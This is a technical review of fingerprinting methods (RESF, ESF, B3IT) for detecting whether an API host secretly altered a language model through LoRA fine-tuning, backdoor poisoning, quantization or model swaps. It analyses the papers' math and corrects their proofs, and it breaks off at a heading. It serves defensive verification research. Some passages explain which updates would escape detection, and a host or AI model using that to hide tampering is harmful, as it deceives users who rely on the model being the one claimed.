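Rounding might help explain why the gap narrows with more training. Full fine-tuning moved the weights about 270 times as far in 256 steps as in one, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. LoRA moved them about 3,300 times as far, so its later steps must have added more distance on average than its first. This could happen if the adapters were merged into the BF16 weights before the measurement. A and B can accumulate changes so small that they would be rounded away in a merge, and as these changes grow, more of the merged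 weights would cross the rounding threshold. Chauvin and colleagues don't report whether they merged the adapters, so this explanation is a guess.

If the host merged the adapter into the model's weights and rounding erased the whole update, the host would be serving the original model and there would be nothing to detect. If the host kept the adapter separate, the update would survive in storage, but rounding could still remove its effect when the software added the adapter's output to the layer's much larger output.

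### Why distance alone does not settle detectability

Chauvin and colleagues treat the L2 distance as a proxy for how hard an update is to detect. The signal ΔᵀFΔ also depends on the direction of the update, and for any one prompt most directions have almost no effect. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 494 million weights but a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a prompt's first-token probabilities depend on fewer than 152,000 independent directions of small weight change, or about 0.03% of the total. Usually only a few tokens are likely to appear, so even fewer directions matter in practice.

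Training moves the weights in directions that change the model's answers to the training examples, so a trained update may produce a much larger signal on related prompts than random noise of the same size. The 256-step LoRA update and the one-step full update have nearly equal lengths, but they may not be equally easy to detect.

A formula from the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues shows which effects on the logits count. At temperature 1, the signal is approximately the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by each token's probability:

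ΔᵀFΔ ≈ Σ p₀(y)(δ(y) − δ̄)²

Here δ(y) is the change in token y's logit and δ̄ is the weighted average change. An update that raises every logit by 5 produces no signal because the probabilities stay the same, and one that changes only the logits of very unlikely tokens produces very little.

A guarantee in the RESF paper also depends on the direction of the update. Hu and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently large update lowers the probability of a fingerprint's most likely token by an amount proportional to the update's size, but their calculation assumes that the update points directly against the gradient of that probability. This is the tester's best case, because it produces the largest drop for a small update of a given size. An update at right angles to the gradient causes no first-order drop, and one that points along it makes the token more likely.

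LoRA also leaves many weights untouched, and a prompt's sensitivity to those weights doesn't help detect the update. For example, a model might have just two weights, one in an attention matrix and one elsewhere, and a LoRA update might change only the attention weight, by 0.01. On one prompt, the Fisher information is 1 for the attention weight and 100 for the other. On a second prompt, the values are 25 and 0. The off-diagonal entries of F are zero for both prompts. The first prompt is about four times as sensitive overall, but its signal is 0.01² × 1 = 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for the second. The tester would need about 85,600 requests with the first prompt and 3,400 with the second.

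RESF chooses its prompts by their sensitivity to changes across all the weights, so it could favour a prompt like the first one. The 2026 theory has a similar gap for attention-only LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues show that when two or more tokens tie for first place, almost every direction of weight change affects the balance between them. But their proof relies on changes to the output layer, the final matrix that produces the logits, which adapters on the attention matrices don't alter. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attention-only update that leaves a tie exactly intact, although a trained update is very unlikely to do so.

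## Theory: which prompts react most to a small change

RESF searches for prompts whose entropy is low but would change steeply if the weights changed. B3IT instead looks for border inputs, on which two or more tokens tie for the highest probability, and sends them at the lowest temperature available. Hu and colleagues describe precedents for both ideas in work on image classifiers, where some researchers searched for inputs with large gradients and others for inputs near a decision boundary. For language models the two rules partly conflict, because an exact tie between two tokens gets the lowest RESF score that a prompt with two possible output tokens can have.

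### The RESF objective

Hu and colleagues measure the sensitivity of a prompt x by the length of its entropy gradient:

S(x) = ‖∇H(x)‖

Here H(x) is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and ∇H(x) lists its slope with respect to every weight. Their search then maximises

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

where λ is a positive constant whose value they don't report. The entropy penalty is there to keep the original model's answers stable.

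Ideally, the search would maximise the KL divergence between the original model and the altered one, but this divergence depends on the update, which the tester doesn't know in advance. Hu and colleagues therefore aim for a large Fisher information F, measured by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. An update of length 1 in a random direction produces, on average, a signal equal to the trace divided by the number of weights, so the trace is a sensible target for a tester who knows nothing about the update's direction.

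Written out, the trace is

tr F = Σ ‖∇p(y)‖² / p(y)

Computing the trace directly takes a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, while computing S takes only one, the gradient of the entropy. S can be used in place of the trace if a large S guarantees a large trace.

### From the entropy gradient to the Fisher information

Differentiating the entropy gives

∇H = −Σ (1 + log p(y)) ∇p(y)

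The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the product of two sums of squares. Applied here, it gives

S² ≤ [ Σ p(y)(1 + log p(y))² ] × [ Σ ‖∇p(y)‖² / p(y) ]

The right-hand bracket is the trace. Hu and colleagues limit the left-hand bracket to (log|V|)², where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, because they take |1 + log p(y)| to be at most log|V|. They conclude that

tr F ≥ S² / (log|V|)²

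But |1 + log p(y)| has no upper limit, because log p(y) keeps falling as a token becomes rarer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log|V| is 11.9, and |1 + log p(y)| exceeds this bound for any token with a probability below about 2.5 in a million. On a prompt whose top token has a probability of 99%, at most about 4,100 of the other tokens can be common enough to stay within the bound.

The argument is easy to repair. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and replacing the 1 in the formula for ∇H with any other constant leaves the result unchanged. Choosing H as the constant gives

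∇H = −Σ (log p(y) + H) ∇p(y)

Since −H is the average of log p(y), the left-hand bracket is the variance of log p(y) over the model's own answers. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (2013) proves that the maximum of this variance depends only on the number of possible outcomes. For 150,000 tokens the maximum is about 36.5, compared with 142 for (log|V|)². So the conclusion of Hu and colleagues is correct, and a bound about four times as strong also holds.

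*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) contains a version for changes of any size. If an update changes the distribution from p₀ to p, then

H(p) − H(p₀) ≤ √( variance of log p₀(y) × Σ (p(y) − p₀(y))² / p₀(y) )

The sum on the right is the signal from the previous section, so an update that raises a prompt's entropy a lot must produce a large signal. With two possible tokens, the variance is at most 0.44, so a rise of 0.1 in entropy implies a signal of at least 0.023.

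An update can produce a detectable signal without changing the entropy. For example, if it moves "Yes" and "No" from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the entropy stays the same, but the signal is 0.17, which a tester could detect with a few dozen requests. So although a large S is good evidence that a prompt is sensitive, a small S is poor evidence that it is insensitive.

### Low entropy and stray answers

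Hu and colleagues also offer two propositions about error rates. Proposition 5.1 concerns the chance that the original model gives some answer other than its most likely token. They claim that

P(miss) ≤ H / log|V|

Two tied tokens are a counterexample to this proposition. Their entropy is 0.693, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 the miss rate should be at most 5.8%, but it is 50%.

For a given entropy, the miss rate is lowest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens, because an even spread needs the least probability to produce that entropy. Hu and colleagues mistakenly assume that the miss rate is highest in this case. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) writes Fano's inequality as a maximum entropy for a given error rate. The inequality therefore gives a lower bound on the miss rate, but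 the proposition uses it as an upper bound.

A valid upper limit on the error rate is half the entropy in bits, or H/(2 ln 2) when H is calculated with natural logarithms. *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists this as an established result. The table compares the two limits for a vocabulary of 150,000.

| Answer probabilities | Entropy | True miss rate | Limit in Proposition 5.1 | Valid limit |
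|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 5.8% | 50% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.898 | 40% | 7.5% | 65% |
| 99%, 1% | 0.056 | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |

The valid limit is 8.6 times as high as Hu and colleagues thought, but lowering the entropy still lowers it in proportion, so the reason for the penalty in J(x) holds.

The mistake also has little effect on how well RESF works as a detector. Hu and colleagues call the miss rate a false-positive probability, but their test compares the answers with the whole stored distribution rather than raising an alarm whenever the top token fails to appear. Its false-positive rate therefore depends on the thresholds of that comparison.

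### The promised drop in probability

Proposition 5.2 is about missed detections. Let p* be the original probability of the fingerprint's top token, G the gradient of that probability, and ‖Δ‖ the size of the update. L limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. Hu and colleagues claim that the new probability is at most

p* − ‖Δ‖‖G‖ + ½L‖Δ‖²

As the previous section explained, a drop of this size needs an update that points directly against the gradient. The proof correctly bounds the first-order change below by −‖Δ‖‖G‖, but then assumes that every update reaches this bound. The calculation supports only a limit on how far the probability could fall.

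The size and sign of the change depend on the direction of the update. A random update to all 494 million weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in the RESF experiments, would typically produce a first-order change about 22,000 times smaller than the predicted drop, and this change would be as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

Training doesn't move the weights at random, so a LoRA update could do much better than this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for the effect of one training step. If the model trains on an example x with answer y, the log-probabilities of its first token on another prompt x′ change by approximately

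−η A(x′) K(x′, x) g(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and g(x, y) gives the direction in which the training error pushes the logits on the example. A(x′) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K(x′, x) compares the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a measure of how similar the prompts are to the model. If those gradients don't overlap, K is zero and the step has no first-order effect on x′, however large S(x′) is. For LoRA, K includes only the gradients with respect to the two trained matrices, A and B.

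RESF finds each fingerprint through a search that starts from random tokens, and the result looks nothing like ordinary training text. Whether its gradients overlap with those of a typical fine-tuning dataset has to be measured. Under the formula, training can also make the fingerprint's top token more likely, because the sign of the change depends on the training answers.

The proposition's final step has a separate problem. Hu and colleagues replace ‖G‖ with S/log|V|, citing their bound on the trace, but the trace covers every token, while G covers only the top one. Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%, and changes to the weights can only move probability between "Sure" and "No". Then G is zero, because "Yes" stays at 60%, but S is positive. The predicted drop in "Yes" would not happen, though a tester who counted all three answers could still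 detect the update.

Hu and colleagues apply the proposition to any sufficiently large update, but their simplified bound applies only to updates no larger than ‖G‖/L. They didn't estimate L, which would have taken a lot of computation, so we don't know how small an update must be to meet this condition.

RESF's score is a reasonable heuristic even without the propositions. A large S guarantees a large trace, and low entropy makes stray answers rarer. Hu and colleagues' test results support combining the two terms better than the proofs do. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one fingerprint and a LoRA update trained on poisoned data, they detected 42% of cases with the full score, 29% when they optimised for S alone and 16% when they optimised for low entropy alone.

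### Border inputs and temperature

Chauvin and colleagues start from the signal itself and ask how it depends on temperature. Their formula, which the previous section gave for temperature 1, becomes

ΔᵀFΔ ≈ (1/T²) Σ p_T(y)(δ(y) − δ̄)²

where δ(y) is still the change in token y's logit, but the weights are now p_T(y), its probability at temperature T. Lowering the temperature has two effects. It magnifies every change in the logits, which gives the factor 1/T², and it concentrates the probability on the highest logits, which can shrink the variance.

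If one token has the highest logit, the variance shrinks faster than 1/T² grows as the temperature T falls. When that token leads the next by g, the probability of the other tokens falls roughly as exp(−g/T). At g = 1 and T = 0.1, 1/T² is 100, but exp(−g/T) is only 0.000045. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the signal in this case falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero.

If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, they share the probability equally however low the temperature T goes. As T falls, the variance approaches the variance of δ among the tied tokens, while 1/T² keeps growing. The signal therefore grows without limit, unless the update changes all the tied logits by exactly the same amount.

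For any real update, this growth stops helping once the temperature is so low that the altered model always gives the same one of the two tokens. The tester still needs about six requests to be confident that the tie has gone, because an unchanged model would give six identical answers 3% of the time.

The theorem also requires an exact tie, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that real-valued logits should almost never tie exactly. They still found many apparent ties, which they attribute to rounding and to nondeterminism in the serving software. If the software stores logits in the BF16 format, it rounds those between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125, so two slightly different logits can easily become equal.

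When the temperature is set to zero, nondeterminism can still add some randomness to the output, much as a small positive temperature would. If arithmetic noise typically moves the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.01, a model whose top two logits are within 0.01 of each other will still produce both tokens across repeated queries. An update that moved the gap by 0.05 would make it produce one of them nearly every time. This is close to what the theorem describes, though the randomness has a different source. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many commercial services behave differently at exactly zero than the theory predicts for temperatures approaching zero, and they suspect the services handle zero as a special case.

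### Why RESF avoids exact ties

The conflict between the two rules is easiest to see with only two possible tokens. Let u be the gap between their logits and p the probability of the leading token at temperature 1. Working through the definitions gives

tr F = p(1 − p)‖∇u‖²

S = u p(1 − p)‖∇u‖

The trace is largest when two tokens tie exactly, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. But S is zero there, because u is zero. Entropy peaks at a tie, so a small change hardly affects it, even though the probabilities change fastest there.

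If ‖∇u‖ is the same for every prompt, S is highest when the leading token has a probability of about 82%. The trace at that point is 42% lower than at a tie. The entropy penalty moves the highest score further from a tie. When λ is half of ‖∇u‖, the score is highest at a leading-token probability of about 94%. When λ is equal to ‖∇u‖ or more, the score is highest when the answer is completely certain, and such a prompt can't detect a small change at all.

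In practice, ‖∇u‖ varies between prompts, and both the trace and S increase with it. RESF's search can find prompts on which the gap is unusually sensitive to the weights. B3IT accepts any prompt that gives more than one answer, so it cannot favour ties with a large ‖∇u‖. Neither paper searches for prompts that have both a tie and a large ‖∇u‖, although an owner with access to the weights could.

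### A worked comparison of ties and gaps

How much a tie helps depends on the temperature. Suppose an update changes the gap between two logits by δ = 0.1. The tester knows which way the gap will move, accepts a 5% false-positive rate and wants to detect the update 80% of the time. By the small-change approximation of the previous section, the number of requests is

n ≈ 6.18 T² / ( δ² p(1 − p) )

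where p is now the leading token's probability at temperature T. Neither paper contains this calculation, and the results below are approximate.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 930 | 136,000 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 420 | 1,700 |
| 0.7 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| 1.0 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 3,100 |

At a temperature of 0.7, a tie needs only about a third fewer requests than a gap of 1. Cutting the temperature to 0.1 divides the number of requests needed for a tie by about 49 and multiplies the number needed for a gap of 1 by about 70.

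The approximation is least accurate at temperature 0.1, where a shift of 0.1 in the gap is not small relative to the temperature. With the exact probabilities, the tie moves from 50% to 73% and needs about 27 requests. The gap of 1 needs roughly 70,000 requests if the update narrows the gap and 260,000 if it widens it. These corrections don't affect the comparison.

For a prompt with a gap g, the formula gives the lowest number of requests at an intermediate temperature, T ≈ g/2.4. That number is about 14(g/δ)², where δ is the shift the tester hopes to detect. With δ = 0.1, a gap of 1 would need about 1,400 requests at temperature 0.42, and a gap of 0.5 about 350 at 0.21. A near-tie can therefore be almost as useful as an exact tie if its gap is no larger than δ.

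### When each rule works better

Border inputs are clearly better for detecting small updates when the tester can set a temperature close to zero and the host respects the setting. If the host fixes the temperature at around 0.7, most of this advantage disappears and the size of the logit shift matters more. At that temperature, a prompt with a logit gap of 1 would need about 490 requests if the update shifts the gap by 0.2, compared with 1,200 for a tie that shifts by only 0.1. RESF's gradient search could find prompts with larger shifts if the gradient it measures overlaps with the LoRA update.

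This may explain why RESF's results got worse at low temperatures. Hu and colleagues recorded their fingerprints at temperature 0.7 and found that detection rates dropped when the model under test ran at 0.3 or 0.1. This drop should occur for prompts with a clear leading token.

At ordinary temperatures an approximate tie is enough, and prompts that produce one are easy to write by hand. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* asks models to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours, but it tests these prompts on swaps of whole models, which cause much larger changes than LoRA fine-tuning.

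An exact tie has another advantage when the tester doesn't know the temperature. Two equal logits give 50% each at any temperature above zero, so a different temperature can't cause a move away from 50%. But if the logits differ by 1 and the temperature is 0.7, widening the gap to 1.1 has the same effect on the two probabilities as lowering the temperature to about 0.64. A test that allows for unknown temperatures can't detect that update from this prompt alone. RESF's test does allow for them, so its fingerprints need at least a third possible answer to reveal such a change.

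For larger updates, a prompt with a clear leading token can work better than one with a tie. If the gap is 1, the temperature is 0.1 and an update shifts the gap by 2 in favour of the second-place token, the model switches from almost always giving one answer to almost always giving the other. One request is then enough to detect the change, compared with about six for a tie. But if the same update favoured the leading token, the answers to the prompt with the gap would barely change, while the tie would still break. A tester who relies on clear leaders therefore needs several fingerprints, so that an update is likely to change the leading token in at least one of them.

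## How optimised fingerprints are made and read

RESF adapts an idea from *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which He, Zhang and Lee address the same problem for image classifiers that run in the cloud. They slightly adjust the pixels of an ordinary photograph to make the classifier's outputs as sensitive as possible to changes in its weights. As in RESF, the owner stores a few of these inputs with the original outputs and later compares the host's outputs with the stored ones.

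*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), a longer account by the same team, gives the derivation. Sensitivity is the squared length of the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. To save computation, the search counts only the final layer's weights, because every attack known at the time changed that layer. This shortcut suits attention-only LoRA poorly, because inputs chosen for their sensitivity to changes in the final layer may not be very sensitive to changes in the attention matrices.

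### Why random answers broke the method

An image classifier gives the same label every time it receives the same image, so one different label proves that something has changed. That is why He and colleagues could guarantee zero false positives. But if a language model answers a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, a tester who treats any other answer as proof of tampering will wrongly accuse an honest host 40% of the time.

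Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), the team behind RESF, had already tried one way round this in *ESF*. *ESF* records the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to produce in reply to each fingerprint, and raises an alarm if an answer is outside that set. An unchanged model can't trigger a false alarm as long as the host samples only from the 50 most likely tokens. But the check ignores how often each token appears. It would miss an update that cut "Yes" from 60% to 20% and raised "No" from 10% to 50%, because both tokens are in the set. RESF keeps the check for unexpected tokens and adds a test of the proportions.

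### Making a fingerprint

The owner starts with 20 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its first layer can process. In Qwen2.5-0.5B an embedding has 896 numbers, so the prompt becomes a table of 17,920 numbers. Hu and colleagues let the search change these numbers freely over 500 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser. Each step adjusts them to raise J, the score that increases with a steeper entropy gradient and decreases with higher entropy.

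The adjusted embeddings rarely match any real tokens, and an API accepts only text. A further 200 steps therefore turn the prompt back into tokens, using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). In its usual form, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, tries some of them and keeps the one that scores best. The final prompt will usually score lower than the adjusted embeddings did, because it is limited to real tokens.

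The search is slow because the score already contains a derivative, the entropy gradient ∇H, whose length is S(x). To improve the prompt, the software has to work out how that length changes with each number in the prompt:

∇ₓS = M∇H / S

M is a table of second derivatives, with a row for each number in the prompt and a column for each weight. For Qwen2.5-0.5B it would have about 9 trillion entries. The software can run backpropagation (the usual method of computing gradients) twice to compute the product M∇H without writing out M, but this takes more time and memory than an ordinary training step.

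It also stops the owner from making fingerprints in batches. Training software normally processes many examples at once and averages their gradients, but RESF requires the length of each prompt's own gradient. If two prompts have gradients of length 3 that point in opposite directions, each has a sensitivity of 3, but their average gradient is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore make one fingerprint at a time. PyTorch, the software they use, has tools for computing separate gradients, but for a model with 7 billion weights at 16-bit precision, each extra gradient would take up about 14 GB of memory.

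At this pace, making 100 fingerprints for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 hours on two Nvidia H20 GPUs, or nearly 5 minutes each. An owner who needs only five could make them in about 24 minutes. The owner does this once for each version of the model, and testers don't have to make any fingerprints themselves.

ESF avoids second derivatives. The final layer multiplies a vector h by its weights to produce the logits, so the slope of each logit with respect to its own row of weights is h. A longer h therefore makes the logits more sensitive to the final layer, and the search only has to lengthen h. On two H20 GPUs, Bai and colleagues needed 147 seconds and 63 GB of memory per candidate fingerprint for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 509 seconds and 101 GB when they optimised the gradient across all layers. They made 2,500 candidates and kept the 500 most sensitive, so each fingerprint they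 kept took about 12 minutes if they made the candidates one at a time.

For LoRA, it matters whether lengthening h also makes the prompt sensitive to the attention weights. Bai and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that any layer's sensitivity lies between two fixed multiples of any other layer's. This doesn't support their conclusion that raising one layer's sensitivity always raises the others'. If the multiples were 0.1 and 10, the final layer's sensitivity could rise by half while another layer's fell. Their experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B is better evidence, because the sensitivity of the last few layers and of the whole network followed the same trend as the final layer's during the search. RESF doesn't need this argument because its score counts every layer directly.

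The methods also differ in how they choose a set of fingerprints. He and colleagues pick images that together activate as many neurons as possible, because when an image leaves a neuron inactive, the weights leading out of that neuron have no effect on the output. Bai and colleagues pick prompts whose h vectors are far apart. Hu and colleagues describe keeping the prompts with the highest sensitivity and lowest entropy, but in their experiments they drew one or five at random from the 100 they had made. Random choice does nothing to prevent all five fingerprints from missing the same update.

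### Recording and querying

To record a fingerprint, the owner runs the original model at temperature 0.7 and stores every first token with a probability above 1%, along with the combined probability of all other tokens, called the unrecorded mass in this section. A tester later sends the fingerprint to the API up to 100 times and counts the first tokens of the answers. The tester applies two rules, E and P, to the counts and stops as soon as either one triggers an alarm.

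The API returns text, so the tester needs the model's tokenizer to split it into tokens. Bai and colleagues assume that the tokenizer is public or that the owner provides access to it. A prompt made from arbitrary tokens may also split differently when the host tokenises it again, and the model would then receive different tokens from the optimised ones. Hu and colleagues don't describe a check for this, though an owner could easily tokenise each finished fingerprint again and discard any that change.

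### Rule E: an unexpected token

Rule E raises an alarm if an unrecorded token appears within the first N queries. The length of this window depends on the unrecorded mass m and the false-positive rate α that the owner allows for this rule:

N = log(1 − α) / log(1 − m), rounded up

Over N queries, an unchanged model produces at least one unrecorded token with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᴺ. Without the rounding, this probability would be exactly α. Hu and colleagues set α to 1% for Rule E. The table gives the window for four values of m.

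| Unrecorded mass | N before rounding | Queries covered | Actual false-alarm chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100.5 | all 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 10.05 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.005 | 2.005 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.0% |

With an unrecorded mass of 0.02, even a single query has a 2% risk of a false alarm, twice the stated limit. Rounding down would keep the risk within the limit, but the window would then be zero queries long, so Rule E would never apply.

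A short window also misses more altered models. If an update makes the model produce an unrecorded token 10% of the time, Rule E detects the change 69% of the time with an 11-query window, but only 10% of the time with a single query. The owner should therefore prefer fingerprints with very little unrecorded mass, which the entropy penalty in the search helps to find.

### Rule P: the wrong proportions

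Rule P compares the counts with the recorded probabilities, after allowing for a host that runs the model at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to T raises each recorded probability to the power β = 0.7/T, after which the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1:

qᵢ(β) = pᵢᵝ / Σⱼ pⱼᵝ

The tester finds the β that best fits the counts, and then adds up the squared differences between the observed counts nᵢ and the expected counts eᵢ:

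χ² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

This is Pearson's chi-square statistic. Each of the K recorded tokens is a category, and all unrecorded tokens together form one more. The statistic has K − 1 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of categories, because the counts must add up to the number of queries and the tester has fitted β.

The test starts at query 30 and runs again after every further query, up to 71 times. Repeated testing gives an unchanged model more chances to trigger a false alarm. Rule P therefore divides its allowed false-positive rate of 5% by 71, which leaves about 0.07% for each test. With three recorded tokens, this raises the alarm threshold from 6.0 to 14.5.

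Take a fingerprint for which the owner has recorded "Yes" at 60%, "Sure" at 30% and "No" at 9.9%, with an unrecorded mass of 0.1%. Rule E covers the first 11 queries. Suppose no unrecorded token appears, and after 100 queries the counts come out in one of two ways:

| Model behind the API | Yes | Sure | No | Fitted β | χ² | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at temperature 0.35 | 78 | 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | no |
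| Altered | 78 | 6 | 16 | 1.2 | 30 | yes |

In the top row, halving the temperature doubles β, and the fitted probabilities match the counts almost perfectly. If the tester had compared the counts directly with the recorded 60%, 30% and 9.9%, χ² would have been 15.1, enough for a false alarm. In the bottom row, "Yes" is as common as in the top row, but "No" appears more often than "Sure". Changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of two tokens, so the fit is poor. If the answers arrived steadily in these proportions, Rule P would raise the alarm at around query 50.

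### Higher temperatures

Softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, and raising the temperature increases the share of the rare ones. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' justification for Rule E, which is that a change of temperature can't give probability to tokens that weren't there before. They concede in their list of limitations that an unchanged model causes more false alarms when it runs at a higher temperature than it did during recording.

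Suppose the unrecorded mass of 0.1% in the example consists of ten tokens at 0.01% each. At temperature 1, their combined probability rises to about 1.2%. This raises the chance that at least one appears in the first 11 queries from 1.1% to 12%.

Many hosts limit this with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. Hu and colleagues set that share to 99% when they recorded their fingerprints. At temperature 0.7, the three recorded tokens in the example have 99.9% of the probability, so a host with the same setting would never return any others. At temperature 1, the three have only 98.8%, so the host could also return two of the ten rare tokens, and the chance of a false alarm from Rule E would be about 2.6%.

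Rule P can't correct for a host that samples at a higher temperature either, because it allows only β values of 1 or more, meaning temperatures of 0.7 or lower. Recording at a higher temperature would help, and Hu and colleagues recommend using the highest one likely in practice. The tester could also ask for a specific temperature, but would then have to trust the host to apply it.

### Too few expected answers

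The chi-square threshold relies on an approximation that works well when every category has a large enough expected count, commonly taken to be at least five. To meet that standard, a token needs a probability of at least 17% after 30 queries, or 5% after 100. RESF searches for prompts on which one token dominates. If that token has a probability of 97%, every other category has an expected count of less than 1 after 30 queries and no more than 3 after 100.

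When an expected count is small, one stray answer can push χ² far above the threshold. In the worked example, the expected number of unrecorded tokens after 30 queries is 0.03. If one has appeared by then, it adds (1 − 0.03)² / 0.03, or about 31, to χ², which is more than twice the threshold. A single unrecorded token at any point in the first 60 queries also takes χ² over the threshold, if the other answers are in their expected proportions.

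Rule P therefore undoes Rule E's limit. An unrecorded token after query 11 raises no alarm under Rule E, but it raises one under Rule P up to query 60. If the host samples from the full distribution at temperature 0.7, an unchanged model has about a 6% chance of producing such a token in 60 queries, which already exceeds Rule P's intended 5% limit on false alarms from all causes. A nucleus setting of 99% would prevent these alarms.

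A very dominant token also causes missed updates. If the top token has a probability of 99.5% and no other token reaches 1%, the owner records only one token. Rule P then has zero degrees of freedom and can't run. Rule E covers three queries, so the other 97 can't trigger an alarm whatever the answers are. With two recorded tokens, Rule P can run, but it will usually miss an update that makes the leading token more likely, because fitting a lower temperature accounts for the shift.

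The owner can fix these problems with the same kind of fingerprint. The owner could use the stored probabilities to simulate the whole procedure many thousands of times, including the repeated tests and the host's likely sampling settings, then choose thresholds that give the intended false-positive rate without relying on the chi-square approximation. The owner could also discard fingerprints with only one recorded token at this stage.

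The thresholds would also need to account for the number of fingerprints. Bai and colleagues raise an alarm if any fingerprint in the set is triggered. Under that rule, five fingerprints with a false-positive rate of 1% each would give an overall rate of nearly 5%. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they combine the results of five fingerprints, so the intended overall rate is unclear.

### Reading two or three tokens

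Each request can return more than one token at little extra cost, and later tokens may reveal a change that the first one doesn't. To use them, Hu and colleagues find the most likely first token for a fingerprint, append it to the prompt, and use the same score to optimise the distribution of the next token. They can repeat this for a third token.

Every extra token needs another full search, so the time needed grows in proportion to the number of tokens. At the speed quoted above, 100 three-token fingerprints for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 24 hours, compared with 8 for one-token fingerprints. Hu and colleagues also don't explain how they keep the first token's distribution sensitive and predictable while they change the prompt to suit the second.

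The stored distribution for the second token applies only when the first token is the expected one. If the most likely first token has a probability of 95%, about 5 of every 100 answers are unusable for the second position. If the most likely second token also has a probability of 95%, about 10 are unusable for the third. If the most likely first token had a probability of only 60%, about 40 would be unusable for the second position, so the extension works best with the low-entropy prompts that are a problem for Rule P.

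ESF can also read several positions, but it allows for different beginnings by storing a larger set of acceptable tokens at later positions. It doesn't check which beginning led to which token, so an altered model can produce a token that would be suspicious after "Yes" but passes because it is normal after "No". Bai and colleagues found that reading only the third token was slightly less useful than reading only the first, but reading all three was better than reading any one.

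## Experiments with one and five optimised fingerprints

Hu and colleagues tested RESF on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-v3-7B. Sets of five fingerprints detected nearly every LoRA update, while a single fingerprint missed most of them on four of the five models. This improvement is larger than expected from simple probability.

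For ordinary fine-tuning, the team trained each model for one pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For poisoning, they planted a backdoor in 500 of the 5,000 examples. They ran each kind of training separately on all the weights, on the last three layers only, and with LoRA. They also compressed each model by storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, and replaced each model with each of the others. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the models.

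| Change | One fingerprint | Five fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ordinary data | 32.01–64.12% | 97.78–99.99% |
| LoRA, poisoned data | 34.85–54.97% | 96.39–99.99% |
| Last three layers, ordinary data | 50.35–73.41% | 99.99% |
| Last three layers, poisoned data | 58.58–73.76% | 99.99% |
| All weights, ordinary data | 75.27–87.72% | 99.99–100% |
| All weights, poisoned data | 75.76–89.40% | 99.99–100% |
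| 8-bit compression | 37.88–82.25% | 97.03–99.99% |
| 4-bit compression | 62.12–86.36% | 99.99–100% |
| A different model | 64.27–93.32% | 99.99–100% |
| No change (false positives) | 0.24–1.52% | 0.01–0.54% |

With one fingerprint, LoRA was harder to detect than training the last three layers, which was harder to detect than training all the weights. This held for every model and both kinds of data. It fits the finding that LoRA changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning. Poisoned data made LoRA easier to detect on two models and harder on three, so the backdoor itself seems to matter little.

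A single fingerprint missed the swap from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B 36% of the time, even though replacing the model is a large change. One possible reason is that the two models are related and may give the same answer to some fingerprints. Another is that some fingerprints have only one recorded token and can hardly raise an alarm.

### How precise the rates are

Hu and colleagues made 100 fingerprints per model and evaluated each one 10 times, but they don't report how many altered models they trained or how many tests each rate is based on. Some of the rates probably come from 66 tests each. Of the 40 one-fingerprint rates for training and compression, 15 match multiples of 1/66 to two decimal places, such as 37.88% (25 out of 66) and 45.45% (30 out of 66), when fewer than one would be expected to match by chance. If RESF's rate of 37.88% against LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B comes from 66 tests,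 its 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 50%.

The rates for five fingerprints must come from a different calculation. A rate of 99.99% requires at least 6,667 tests, because one miss in fewer tests would round to a lower rate. The team may have drawn many random sets of five fingerprints from the same stored results. That would give a precise average for those fingerprints and altered models, but it wouldn't show how much the rate would vary with new ones. All the training data came from Alpaca, so it is unclear how well the fingerprints would detect LoRA updates trained on other data, such as medical text or code.

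### Where the 98.80% comes from

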